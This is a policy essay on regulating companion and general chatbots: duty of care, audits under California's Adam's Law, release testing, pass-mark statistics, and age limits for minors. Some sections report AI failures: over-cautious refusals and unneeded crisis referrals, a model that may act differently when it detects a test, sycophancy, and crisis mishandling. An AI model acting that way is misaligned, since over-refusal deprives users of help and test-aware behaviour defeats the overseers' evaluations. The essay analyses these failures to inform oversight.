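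Nonnecke answers the worry that regulation will hold back innovation by pointing out that the American car industry still contributes $1.2 trillion to the economy after decades of safety rules. This shows that an industry can survive regulation, but it is weaker evidence for a general duty of care, because much car regulation sets detailed technical standards. Her other example, the government's five-star safety ratings, works because buyers can compare cars on the same crash tests, but there is no comparable official rating for chatbots.

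Companies also fear unlimited liability, since hundreds of millions of people use the largest chatbots. The need to prove causation limits this risk. Legislators can limit it further by leaving enforcement to a regulator or capping penalties. Australia's maximum fine is 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

Replacing the duty with a list of required safeguards would not necessarily reduce liability. Under the SAFE KIDS Act, a company that failed to provide one could owe $1,000 per violation for each user. For a chatbot with a million covered users, one missing safeguard could cost $1 billion.

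### Free speech and over-cautious chatbots

Free speech was a major objection to the Australian draft. The opposition argued in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft would give politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech". In the United States, a company could challenge a duty of care under the First Amendment, especially if a regulator used it to dictate what a chatbot may say.

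Supporters can reply that the duty concerns a product's design, not the opinions it expresses. This is a good answer for time limits, parental alerts and memory settings, but design and expression are harder to separate in how a chatbot talks, as they were in Garcia's case. Supporters can also cite Balkin's theory that the state can restrict how professionals use their clients' trust and information in ways it could not restrict strangers. But American courts might not accept that a chatbot company has such a relationship with its users, and in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection.

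A duty of care could also make chatbots less useful to people in distress. A company is more likely to be sued over something its chatbot wrote than over help it withheld, and American law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. The company's safest legal response might be to display a hotline number and end the conversation. ChatGPT for Teens already offers crisis resources to some users who don't need them, as the test prompts about ADHD showed. Broad restrictions on features could have similar drawbacks. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that a feature that harms one child may be valuable for another.

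In principle the Hand test accounts for this, because the help that users lose counts as part of a safeguard's burden. But a court hears from the family of someone who died, and probably not from people whom a similar conversation helped through a bad night. Legislators could partly correct this imbalance by stating that abandoning a user in a crisis can also breach the duty. Fraser and colleagues suggest that companies adjust a chatbot's tone and pacing before blocking a conversation. Companies could also test for excessive refusals, as Anthropic already does.

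Careless drafting could make over-caution worse. The SAFE KIDS Act would bar companies from knowingly or recklessly offering children a chatbot that attempts to "diagnose or treat" their mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. The aim is sensible, but a cautious company might respond by refusing to discuss depression with teenagers at all.

### Box-ticking

A company can complete a risk assessment, appoint a safety team and publish a report while its chatbot still mishandles long conversations. Fraser and colleagues see a risk of box-ticking even in Australia's industry codes, which have the strongest accountability rules of those they compared. They think completing specific requirements should not be enough to prove that a company met its duty.

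Some of the bills follow the same principle. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a company could not prove it had been careful just by following industry norms. Under the SAFE KIDS Act, passing an audit would not protect a company from lawsuits under other laws. Families would still depend on state law, because the act would not let them sue under its own provisions.

If following a checklist no longer protects a company, the duty becomes vague again, because a company could do everything the regulator recommended and still lose. A reasonable compromise would be to treat compliance as evidence of care that a regulator or an injured person could rebut. A company that followed the guidance would usually win, but not if its own records showed that it knew its chatbot was failing. The published evaluations that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed could help outsiders challenge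 a company's claim that it was careful, provided the tests measured how the chatbot behaves with real users.

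## What would mandatory testing before release involve?

Mandatory testing would require a company to show that its chatbot meets a fixed standard before releasing it to the public. No American law enacted so far requires this. Even California's Adam's Law requires only a risk assessment, without setting a standard the chatbot must meet. Testers could check within days how a chatbot responds to simulated people in crisis, but finding out whether it makes people lonelier over a year would take much longer.

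### Who would do the testing

| Model | Who tests | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tests with published results | The developer | How the chatbot handles conversations the developer wrote | The developer also chooses the grading |
| Independent audits | An outside auditor whom the company pays | Whether the company follows its own safety rules | Can turn into a check of paperwork |
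| Licensed verifiers | Private organizations with a government license | Whether the chatbot meets a public standard | Companies may look for the most lenient verifier |
| Star ratings | An independent body | How products compare | A bad rating doesn't stop a release |
| Clinical trials | Researchers | Whether the chatbot changes people's health | Slow, and likely to miss rare harms |

Requiring companies to publish their own test results would cost the least, because the largest companies already run the tests. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, and it recommends that legislators require more transparency. Adam's Law does little about this, because a company must post a "high-level description" of how it protects children but can keep the risk assessment that contains its test results private.

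### The audits California nearly had

OpenAI and Common Sense Media first proposed competing ballot measures in California. On January 9, 2026, they merged the two into a single measure, which Common Sense Media (2026) called "the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the nation". The joint version dropped the right to sue that Common Sense had originally included, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

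The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required annual audits under rules written by the attorney general. Auditors would have had to test the chatbot's replies through test accounts, without reading real children's conversations. The companies' own risk assessments would have been narrower, covering only "severe harm", which the measure defined as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Separate clauses dealt with emotional dependence.

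Child safety groups said the measure offered too little protection, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Critics also wanted the legislature to handle the subject, and the two sponsors halted the effort, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July staff analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Legislators built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which became Adam's Law, but the audits became weaker in the process.

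| | January ballot measure | SB 1119 in late June | Adam's Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Every year | Every two years, starting by 2029, and before some riskier changes |
| Attorney general writes audit rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auditor must test real replies | Yes | Left to the attorney general's rules | No |
| Who gets the full report | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, but only on request and for cause |

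The most serious loss is the requirement to test real replies. Under Adam's Law, an auditor reports whether the company has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law, and describes the tests the company ran. The auditor may run other tests but doesn't have to. A company could therefore get a good report even if its chatbot mishandles long conversations.

The June version would also have given researchers access to anonymized audit data and required the attorney general to publish a yearly report. Under the final law, the public gets a high-level summary on the company's website. Cost may be one reason for the change, since the Senate Committee on Appropriations had warned in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) of significant one-time costs for writing the rules and major annual costs for the public report.

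Industry pressure may be another. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter from a business coalition, called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported the final version, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

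### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom favors licensed private verifiers. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of failed crisis responses, and license private organizations to check whether products achieve them. These verifiers could design their own tests and update them as chatbots change, without waiting for a new law.

Companies would probably choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient verifier could win more business. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest when they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could assign verifiers at random, or repeat some of their tests and withdraw licenses from those that were too lenient. But repeating tests takes expert government staff, and private verifiers are attractive partly because they reduce the need for such staff.

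Fathom says that OpenAI's shelved adult mode had failed in testing to filter out illegal kinds of content, and that its age checks had error rates above 10%. A verifier applying a 1% limit on age-check errors could have blocked the launch even if OpenAI had wanted to go ahead.

### Star ratings like those for cars

In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) proposes safety ratings for chatbots modeled on Euro NCAP, the European program that has crash-tested new cars and rated their safety in stars since 1997. Goutbeek wants the EU to support the ratings through its planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law.

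Euro NCAP can't ban a car, but when it gave the Rover 100 one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Carmakers had told the European Parliament that there was little room to improve safety further, but they improved it once buyers could compare ratings. In real crashes, the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. This correlation may partly reflect careful drivers buying safer cars, but it suggests that the tests measure real differences in safety.

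Ratings might influence parents and schools in the same way. They would probably have less influence on an adult who is already attached to a companion chatbot. Chatbots also change much faster than cars, so each rating would need to carry a date and expire soon after it.

A rating body would need access to the products. Goutbeek wants the law to stop companies from using terms of service or technical barriers to block independent testers. This rule is inexpensive and useful, provided it covers the consumer app as well as the API, because the same model can behave differently in each. Goutbeek suggests that the EU's AI Office or a new nonprofit could run the ratings, or that a few countries could start on their own, as Britain did with crash tests before Euro NCAP existed.

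### Clinical trials

Makers of higher-risk medical devices often have to show through trials that their products are safe and effective. Trials are the only method in the table that measures what happens to users. They make sense for a chatbot sold as a depression treatment, whose maker can keep the same version on sale for years.

Trials are poorly suited to ChatGPT because OpenAI would probably replace the model before a trial ended. They would also have to be impractically large to detect rare harms. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubles the risk of something that normally happens to one person in 10,000.

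European rules discourage even voluntary trials. Goutbeek points out that a researcher who studies a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients has to treat it as a medical device and go through the required registration and approval, even though the same patients can already use it at home. Exempting such research from these rules would produce better evidence without requiring a trial before every release.

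### Writing and running the test

A practical release test would rely on simulated conversations. It should start with harms that a transcript can reveal, such as poor responses to a crisis, reinforcement of delusions, sexual exchanges with minors, and pressure on users to keep talking. It should also include harmless conversations about sad subjects, so that a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss anything difficult.

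Clinicians should help write the scenarios. Liao and colleagues based their simulated users partly on a Singaporean study of people who had died by suicide, and made sure the simulated users together showed ten recognized warning signs. Mental health practitioners then reviewed the users and prompts. The researchers also designed the users for a setting where people speak English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish. A release test should cover every language in which a company offers its chatbot, because models trained mainly on English may be less safe in other languages.

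A language model would then play each user. Liao and colleagues tried conversations of 10 to 30 turns and chose 20, because most had settled into a pattern by about 15. Some failures take longer to appear. Goutbeek cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan and note for a supposed 13-year-old after 65 minutes. The simulated users should also return for later sessions with the chatbot's memory turned on. If companies supplied test accounts whose dates could be moved forward, testers might be able to simulate several months of conversations in an afternoon.

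A second model could grade every reply, and clinicians could check a random sample. An average score can hide one terrible reply, so some failures should count however good the other replies are. For example, Liao and colleagues did not give a chatbot full marks for recognizing the danger in a conversation if it missed even one message about a suicide plan or attempt.

The definitions also need checking. Only two-thirds of the experts who reviewed the study accepted its definition of "substituting professional care", which the researchers then revised. In the companion apps, this behavior increased more than any other when users moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, so a small change in the definition could noticeably change an app's score.

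### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should depend on the type of failure. The Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% threshold for offering help may be reasonable for crisis referrals, but it would be much too low for avoiding replies that encourage suicide.

For the most serious failures, a regulator could require a long run of test conversations with no failures. If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 3,000 conversations without a failure rule out a failure rate above 0.1%.

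The table applies this to the 1.2 million people a week who, by OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The calculation assumes that each person has one conversation and that real conversations are as difficult as those in the test.

| Failure rate | Clean conversations needed to rule out a higher rate | People affected each week at this rate |
|---|---|---|
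| 5% | about 60 | 60,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 120 |

Existing tests are much smaller than the last two rows require. Liao and colleagues had 120 conversations with each chatbot, so even a perfect result would have ruled out only failure rates above 2.5%. That sample was large enough to show that Replika did much worse than Claude, but not to approve a product for hundreds of millions of people.

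The 3,000 conversations also have to be varied. If testers run 100 scenarios 30 times each, the results are not independent, because a chatbot that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. If the correlation between results within a scenario is 0.1, the usual correction divides the 3,000 by 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, leaving the equivalent of about 770 independent conversations. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 0.4%. Writing more scenarios would therefore help more than repeating the old ones.

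If the test allows no failures, even a good product can fail it. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, would still fail the 3,000-conversation test about a quarter of the time. The regulator could instead allow one failure in a test of about 4,700 conversations, which gives the same assurance.

However, unlimited retakes would defeat the purpose of testing. A chatbot that fails in exactly 0.1% of conversations has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it would probably pass at least once in 14 tries. Companies should have to report every attempt and fix something before they try again.

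### Releasing a chatbot in stages

Passing a simulated test doesn't guarantee good behavior with real people, so the company could first release the model to a small share of users. By the same estimates, 1% of ChatGPT's users would include about 12,000 people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the new model failed 0.1% of them, the company could expect about 12 failures in the first week. It could then stop the release before the model reached the other 99% of users.

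A staged release works only if the company can recognize failures, which its software will sometimes miss. It also exposes real people to a product that is still being tested. The first group should therefore include only adults, and the company should be able to restore the old model immediately. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o mainly measured whether people liked it. A staged release for safety would compare how the old and new models respond to people in distress, and would expand only if the new one did at least as well.

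### What counts as a new version

Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment when an update "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. But a company may not know whether behavior has changed until it tests the update. OpenAI expected the sycophantic GPT-4o update to be subtle, so under this definition it might have concluded that no new assessment was necessary.

A better rule would require a short test and a full one. Any change to the model, its standing instructions, its memory or its filters would trigger the short test, an automated run of perhaps 300 conversations that could be done overnight. The company would run the full test if the short one found a serious failure or a clear change in behavior, and whenever it switched to a new model. The maker of a companion app that runs on another company's model would also have to retest when the supplier changed that model.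 Because companies can miss or hide changes, the regulator could also require a full test every six months.

Urgent repairs need an exception to mandatory testing before release. Nobody would have benefited if OpenAI had waited for approval before changing the system prompt to curb GPT-4o's sycophancy. A company should be able to restore an earlier version or tighten a safeguard immediately, and test the change afterward.

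### Training to the test

If companies know the test conversations, they can train a chatbot to do well on those and little else. The chatbot might respond well to the test's simulated widow but badly to a real one who describes her grief in different words. Liao and colleagues share their test conversations only with verified researchers, which helps, but a company's own researchers might qualify.

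A regulator could publish some scenarios so that companies know what to expect, and keep the rest secret. If a chatbot did much better on the published scenarios than on the secret ones, it had probably been trained to pass them. The regulator would need to replace the secret scenarios regularly, because a company can record whatever testers send to its app.

A chatbot may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it. Testers can reduce the risk by using ordinary accounts and imitating the typos, pauses and changes of subject in real conversations.

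### Slow harms

Some harms don't show up in any single reply. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the trial by MIT and OpenAI. Among people assigned personal topics, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% in 28 days, while the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. People assigned non-personal topics hardly changed. These were stated preferences, and people may not act on them. But a chatbot could produce this change through a month of polite, sensible conversations and still pass every test described above.

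At release, testers could measure traits that earlier trials have linked to attachment, such as the warmth score that Kirk and colleagues developed. The rest of the assessment requires monitoring after release. Shi and colleagues want major platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with loneliness and less contact with other people. An association would not by itself show that heavy use causes loneliness, because lonely people may use chatbots more. A company could learn more by randomly giving some consenting adults a less personal version for several months, then comparing the groups.

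### Costs for small companies

The American Innovators Network, which opposed SB 1119, argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The concern is reasonable because much of the cost of a test doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. Suppose a full test costs $200,000. That would be a trivial expense for OpenAI, but a company with $1 million in annual revenue would spend a fifth of that revenue on each test.

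Exempting small companies would leave out many of the companion apps that most need testing. A shared public test would be better. If the regulator paid clinicians to write the scenarios and check the grading, each company would pay only to run the conversations. At an assumed $2 each, 3,000 conversations would cost $6,000.

The regulator could also require fewer test conversations from apps with fewer users. If an app had 100,000 weekly users and the same share of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent as on ChatGPT, that would be about 150 people a week. Passing all of 300 test conversations would rule out a failure rate above 1%, which would limit the expected failures to one or two a week. But each person in danger could still face ten times the risk that a 0.1% limit allows, and companion apps may attract more vulnerable users. A smaller test is therefore easier to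 defend for a new app than for an established one.

### Incident reporting

Incident reports can reveal problems that testers did not anticipate. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies that allow children to use their chatbots to let outsiders report child safety incidents to them directly. The attorney general must also set up a public complaint system by January 2028, according to the text published by CalMatters. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

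The law doesn't require the company to tell the state about such a case. The final version also dropped a provision that would have let people who used a company's reporting system see other people's reports, so a parent who reports a dangerous reply may never learn that fifty others have reported the same one. A stronger rule would give companies a short deadline to report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator, which could publish the pattern without names or transcripts.

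The number of reports would be a poor measure of how dangerous a product is, because many families never see the conversations and news coverage of one case can prompt reports of older ones. But the regulator could turn each confirmed failure into a new test scenario for every company. It could also check whether products with high test scores cause fewer serious incidents among similar users. If they don't, the test is probably measuring the wrong things.

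## Should minors be kept off companion chatbots?

Companion apps respond so badly to simulated teenagers in a crisis that there is a good case for keeping minors off them until they improve. The case for keeping minors off general-purpose chatbots is much weaker. Either exclusion depends on age checks that make mistakes and does not protect adults.

Excluding minors appeals to legislators because it doesn't require them to agree on what a safe chatbot is. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI disagreed on about a quarter of them. Age limits are also familiar to legislators, who already set them for alcohol, tobacco and gambling. But they still have to decide what counts as a companion chatbot, which is difficult because most emotional use happens on products sold for other purposes.

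### AB 1064 and the governor's veto

California's AB 1064, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, or engaging in sexually explicit conversations. Probably no language model could have met this safety standard, or the similar one in the earlier version of Connecticut's bill.

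Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message he supported the bill's aim but said its restrictions were so broad that they could unintentionally lead to a "total ban" on minors' use of these products. He also argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely, and that keeping them away from it would not prepare them for a world where it is everywhere.

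His first reason is convincing, given the bill's wording. The second is a better argument for letting teenagers use ChatGPT than for letting them use Replika, because they can learn how AI works without a companion chatbot.

### The GUARD Act

The *GUARD Act*, a US Senate bill, would explicitly bar anyone under 18 from using an "AI companion", even with a parent's permission. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Companies would have to verify that every user of a companion is an adult. They could accept an identity document, age information from a bank, phone or app store account, or another commercially reasonable method. A typed birth date alone would not be enough.

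The original bill required age checks for nearly all chatbots. The Judiciary Committee limited the requirement to companion chatbots, which it defined as those that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways. The first is by showing persistent affection or "engag[ing] in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is by keeping up a persona and presenting themselves as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

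Replika clearly fits this definition, but ChatGPT is a harder case. Many users tell it about their emotions, and it responds warmly, so a court might decide that it simulates emotional interaction. OpenAI would then have to freeze every existing American account until the user proved they were an adult, and teenagers would lose access to ChatGPT. Hawley has said that the bill doesn't ban chatbots altogether and that its approach is "very modest", according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. But the definition could produce a much broader ban than he suggests, and fines of up to $250,000 per violation might lead a cautious company to comply before a court decides whether the definition covers its chatbot.

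### The CHATBOT Act's family accounts

The *CHATBOT Act*, a US Senate bill, would leave the decision to parents. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2026. A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, in which a parent controls time limits, notifications, rewards and how long the chatbot remembers what the child has written. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. If the parent consented but did not set up a family account, the teenager's settings would stay at their most protective level.

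Parents with a family account could read a full record of their child's conversations and use tools to analyze it. They might discover a crisis that the company's software had missed. This access could also stop a teenager from asking about abuse at home or about being gay, and some of those teenagers have nobody else to ask. Alerting parents only to signs of serious danger would intrude less, but it would depend on the company's software recognizing the danger.

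As introduced, the bill covers only services that provide a chatbot "as [their] primary function". A chatbot inside a social network or search engine might therefore be exempt, as it could have been under several of the state bills modeled on Oregon's law. The committee also added a duty to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

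| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Minors' access | None to AI companions | With a family account (under 13) or a parent's consent (13–17) |
| Age checks | For every user of an AI companion | None required; the rules apply if the company knows, or should know, that the user is a minor |
| Existing accounts | Frozen until the user proves to be an adult | Closed for known minors without a family account or consent |
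| Status in early December 2026 | Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30; awaiting a vote by the full Senate | Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on August 5; awaiting a vote by the full Senate |

Both bills won unanimous committee votes, but neither has passed Congress. The Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act in a package with the Kids Online Safety Act, and the House had already passed a rival package in June. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the House version leaves out the Senate's requirement that technology companies "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors. In October lawmakers still had no agreement on the competing bills, though some hoped for a compromise after the midterm elections, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).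 Rules for chatbots could therefore stall because of a dispute mainly about social media.

### How companies establish a user's age

Companies use four main methods of age assurance, and they often combine them:

- **Declaration.** The user types a birth date. This is cheap and private, but a child can simply lie.
- **Estimation from behavior.** Software looks for patterns, such as when people use the account and what they discuss. Users don't have to do anything, but the company has to analyze their activity, and the estimate takes time. ChatGPT's system failed to identify the supposed 13-year-olds in the Youth AI Safety Institute's week-long test.
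- **Face estimation.** Software guesses an age from a selfie without needing to know who the person is. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated such software in 2024, the best average error on visa photographs was about three years. That hardly matters for a 40-year-old, but it can easily put a 17-year-old on the wrong side of the line.
- **Documents.** The user submits a passport or driver's license, or a bank or app store confirms an age that it has already checked. This is the most accurate method, but it creates sensitive records and excludes people without the right papers.

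Whatever method a company uses to estimate users' ages, it has to choose how strict to be. A stricter setting keeps out more minors but also shuts out more adults.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 10%, or 1 million | 2%, or 200,000 |
| Adults treated as minors | 5%, or 4.5 million | 20%, or 18 million |
| Adults as a share of everyone blocked | 33% | 65% |

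The lenient setting classifies 94.5% of users correctly but lets a million minors through. The strict setting stops most of those minors, but almost two-thirds of the people it blocks are adults. The company could let those adults prove their age with a document, but if 5% of the 18 million had no suitable document, 900,000 would still lose access.

A two-step check of this kind at least spares most adults from showing a document. There is also reason to match the check to the risk, because wrongly giving an adult the teenage version of ChatGPT is a nuisance, while wrongly freezing an adult's companion account could cut them off from a character they have talked to for years.

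### The case for keeping minors out

Supporters of a ban usually start with adolescent brain development. The 2025 essay *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in judgment and emotional regulation, is among the last brain regions to mature. It argues that lonely teenagers can come to depend on a companion that is always attentive and never judges, and that this can make it harder for them to develop social skills. It recommends banning emotionally immersive companions for minors, especially those that allow private conversations without adult oversight.

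The biology makes the danger plausible, but it doesn't show that companion chatbots stunt social development, and none of the large trials studied children. The biology also doesn't justify setting the limit at 18, since the brain keeps maturing into the mid-twenties. Fraser and colleagues are rightly cautious in writing that long exposure to artificial intimacy "may impair" children's ability to form relationships.

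Surveys show that teenagers take these products seriously, though less so than the essay suggests. According to the essay, 31% of teenagers found talking to an AI companion more enjoyable than talking to friends. In Common Sense Media's survey, that figure was the share of teenage users who found the conversations as satisfying as talking to friends or more satisfying, so most users still preferred their friends.

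Common Sense Media has recommended since 2025 that nobody under 18 use companion apps. The best support for this comes from the crisis tests described earlier, in which companion apps did much worse than most general-purpose chatbots. The apps failed often enough that a legislator could conclude a 14-year-old should not be alone with one, even without knowing how chatbots affect the brain.

This argument also implies that exclusion should end if the apps improve. The essay compares companion chatbots to tobacco and alcohol, but a company can change how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user, while no redesign would make a cigarette suitable for a child. A law could bar minors from any companion chatbot that has not passed an independent test. This would give companies a reason to fix their chatbots, which a permanent ban would not.

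### Privacy, parents and less guarded apps

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, accepts that the concerns behind the GUARD Act are real and that the committee improved the bill. EFF still opposes the bill, mainly because of the age checks. Millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank, and others would rather give up a service than link their identity to it. People confide unusually private things to companion chatbots, so they have good reason to want anonymity.

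The GUARD Act would require companies to collect as little age data as possible, encrypt it when they transmit it, and share it with nobody. These rules reduce the risk of a breach but don't remove it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users from an outside contractor, including people who had appealed decisions about their age. The bill also allows any other commercially reasonable method that works "with reasonable certainty", which might include estimating age from a face, so EFF goes too far when it describes all the permitted methods as tied to a person's real identity.

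EFF also objects that the GUARD Act overrides parents. A family might want an isolated teenager to practice conversation with a chatbot, and a parent on military deployment might set up an AI storyteller for a young child. The CHATBOT Act would allow both, but EFF's Mullin (2026) rejects it as a "one-size-fits-all mandate" in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The bill's consent rule would legally treat a 17-year-old who wants help with an essay much like a 13-year-old, unless the service was purely educational.

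*The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, published by the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, argues that the bill would make adults hand over identifying information to prove they are not minors. The bill as introduced states that companies need not verify anyone's age. But they would be liable if they should have known a user was a minor, so some would probably check everyone's age to be safe.

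ITIF agrees that recent deaths show a need for regulation, but it thinks bans and universal age checks repeat the mistakes of social media policy. It proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would mark a phone or computer as a child's when setting it up, and the device would pass that signal to apps and websites, which would have to block age-restricted content. Adults would not have to prove their age. From 2027, California will require operating systems to pass on a similar age signal.

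The flag is a sensible default because it collects little data, but it works only if a parent turns it on. Children whose parents pay little attention would remain unprotected, and they may be the most likely to look to a chatbot for comfort.

Access to information matters most if a ban covers general-purpose chatbots. Millions of young Americans have asked generative AI for mental health advice, and some of them would otherwise get none. A ban limited to romantic or character-based apps would restrict their access much less.

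Any ban could also send teenagers to apps that ignore the law, and experience with pornography suggests that many would go. After American states required age checks on pornographic sites, Lang and colleagues (2025) found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half. Searches for a big site that did not comply rose by about half, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by about a quarter. Searches don't measure visits directly, but these changes suggest that users looked for other ways to get pornography more than they gave it up. Companion apps are also cheap to build on open models, so new ones are likely to keep appearing. A ban therefore needs some way to reach small foreign apps, perhaps through the app stores.

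### What happened at Character.AI

The closest real example of exclusion is Character.AI, which announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced that limit. It introduced its own age-estimation software, backed by an outside verification service, and offered teenagers "Stories", a form of interactive fiction, in place of open-ended chat.

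Character.AI said minors made up less than 10% of its users. But the 9% of American teenagers who told Pew they used it would come to nearly two million people. That November, the Wall Street Journal described teenagers saying tearful goodbyes to their characters. The gradual reduction probably helped, but four weeks is a short time to end a relationship that a user may have kept up for a year.

There seem to be no good public figures on how many of these teenagers stopped using companion chatbots, moved to another app or got past the age check. A teenager who moved to ChatGPT would probably get a better response in a crisis, but one who moved to another companion app might be no safer. The restriction shows that a company can shut out most of its declared minors within a month, but not that the teenagers were better off afterward.

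Barring minors did not end the company's legal problems either. States were still raising concerns about its safety practices when it went bankrupt a year later. But other companies may also bar minors, because Adam's Law exempts them from most of its duties if they do. For a small companion app, checking ages could be cheaper than making the chatbot safe for children. The app could then remain as dangerous as before for adults.

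### What is proposed for vulnerable adults

Adult users can be at risk too. Some of the people whose deaths led to lawsuits, such as Jonathan Gavalas, were adults. The GUARD Act would give adults little protection beyond notices that a chatbot is not human and not a licensed professional. The bill's first version would also have made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that encourages suicide, whatever the user's age, but the committee limited that offense to chatbots that target minors.

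Fraser and colleagues argue that everyone is vulnerable to some degree, depending on their relationships and circumstances, and that vulnerability isn't confined to a fixed group such as children. A recently widowed man of 60 may be in more danger from a companion app than a contented 17-year-old. Fraser and colleagues therefore want a duty of care to cover all users.

Other proposals concern what happens in a crisis. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposes that a trained human join the conversation if it continues in a life-threatening direction, because a person who feels hopeless or ashamed may not call a hotline. This could help adults as much as teenagers, but it would need a large staff. If only 1% of the ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent needed a human, staff would have to join about 12,000 conversations a week. In August 2025 OpenAI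 said it was exploring a cheaper option, which would let users choose a trusted contact in advance and have the chatbot help them reach that person.

With voluntary limits, companies would not have to decide which adults are too fragile for their products. Gamblers in Britain can bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites with one registration, and a companion app could let users set a daily limit that takes a week to undo. Companies that build the default settings California will require for children could offer the same settings to adults at little extra cost.
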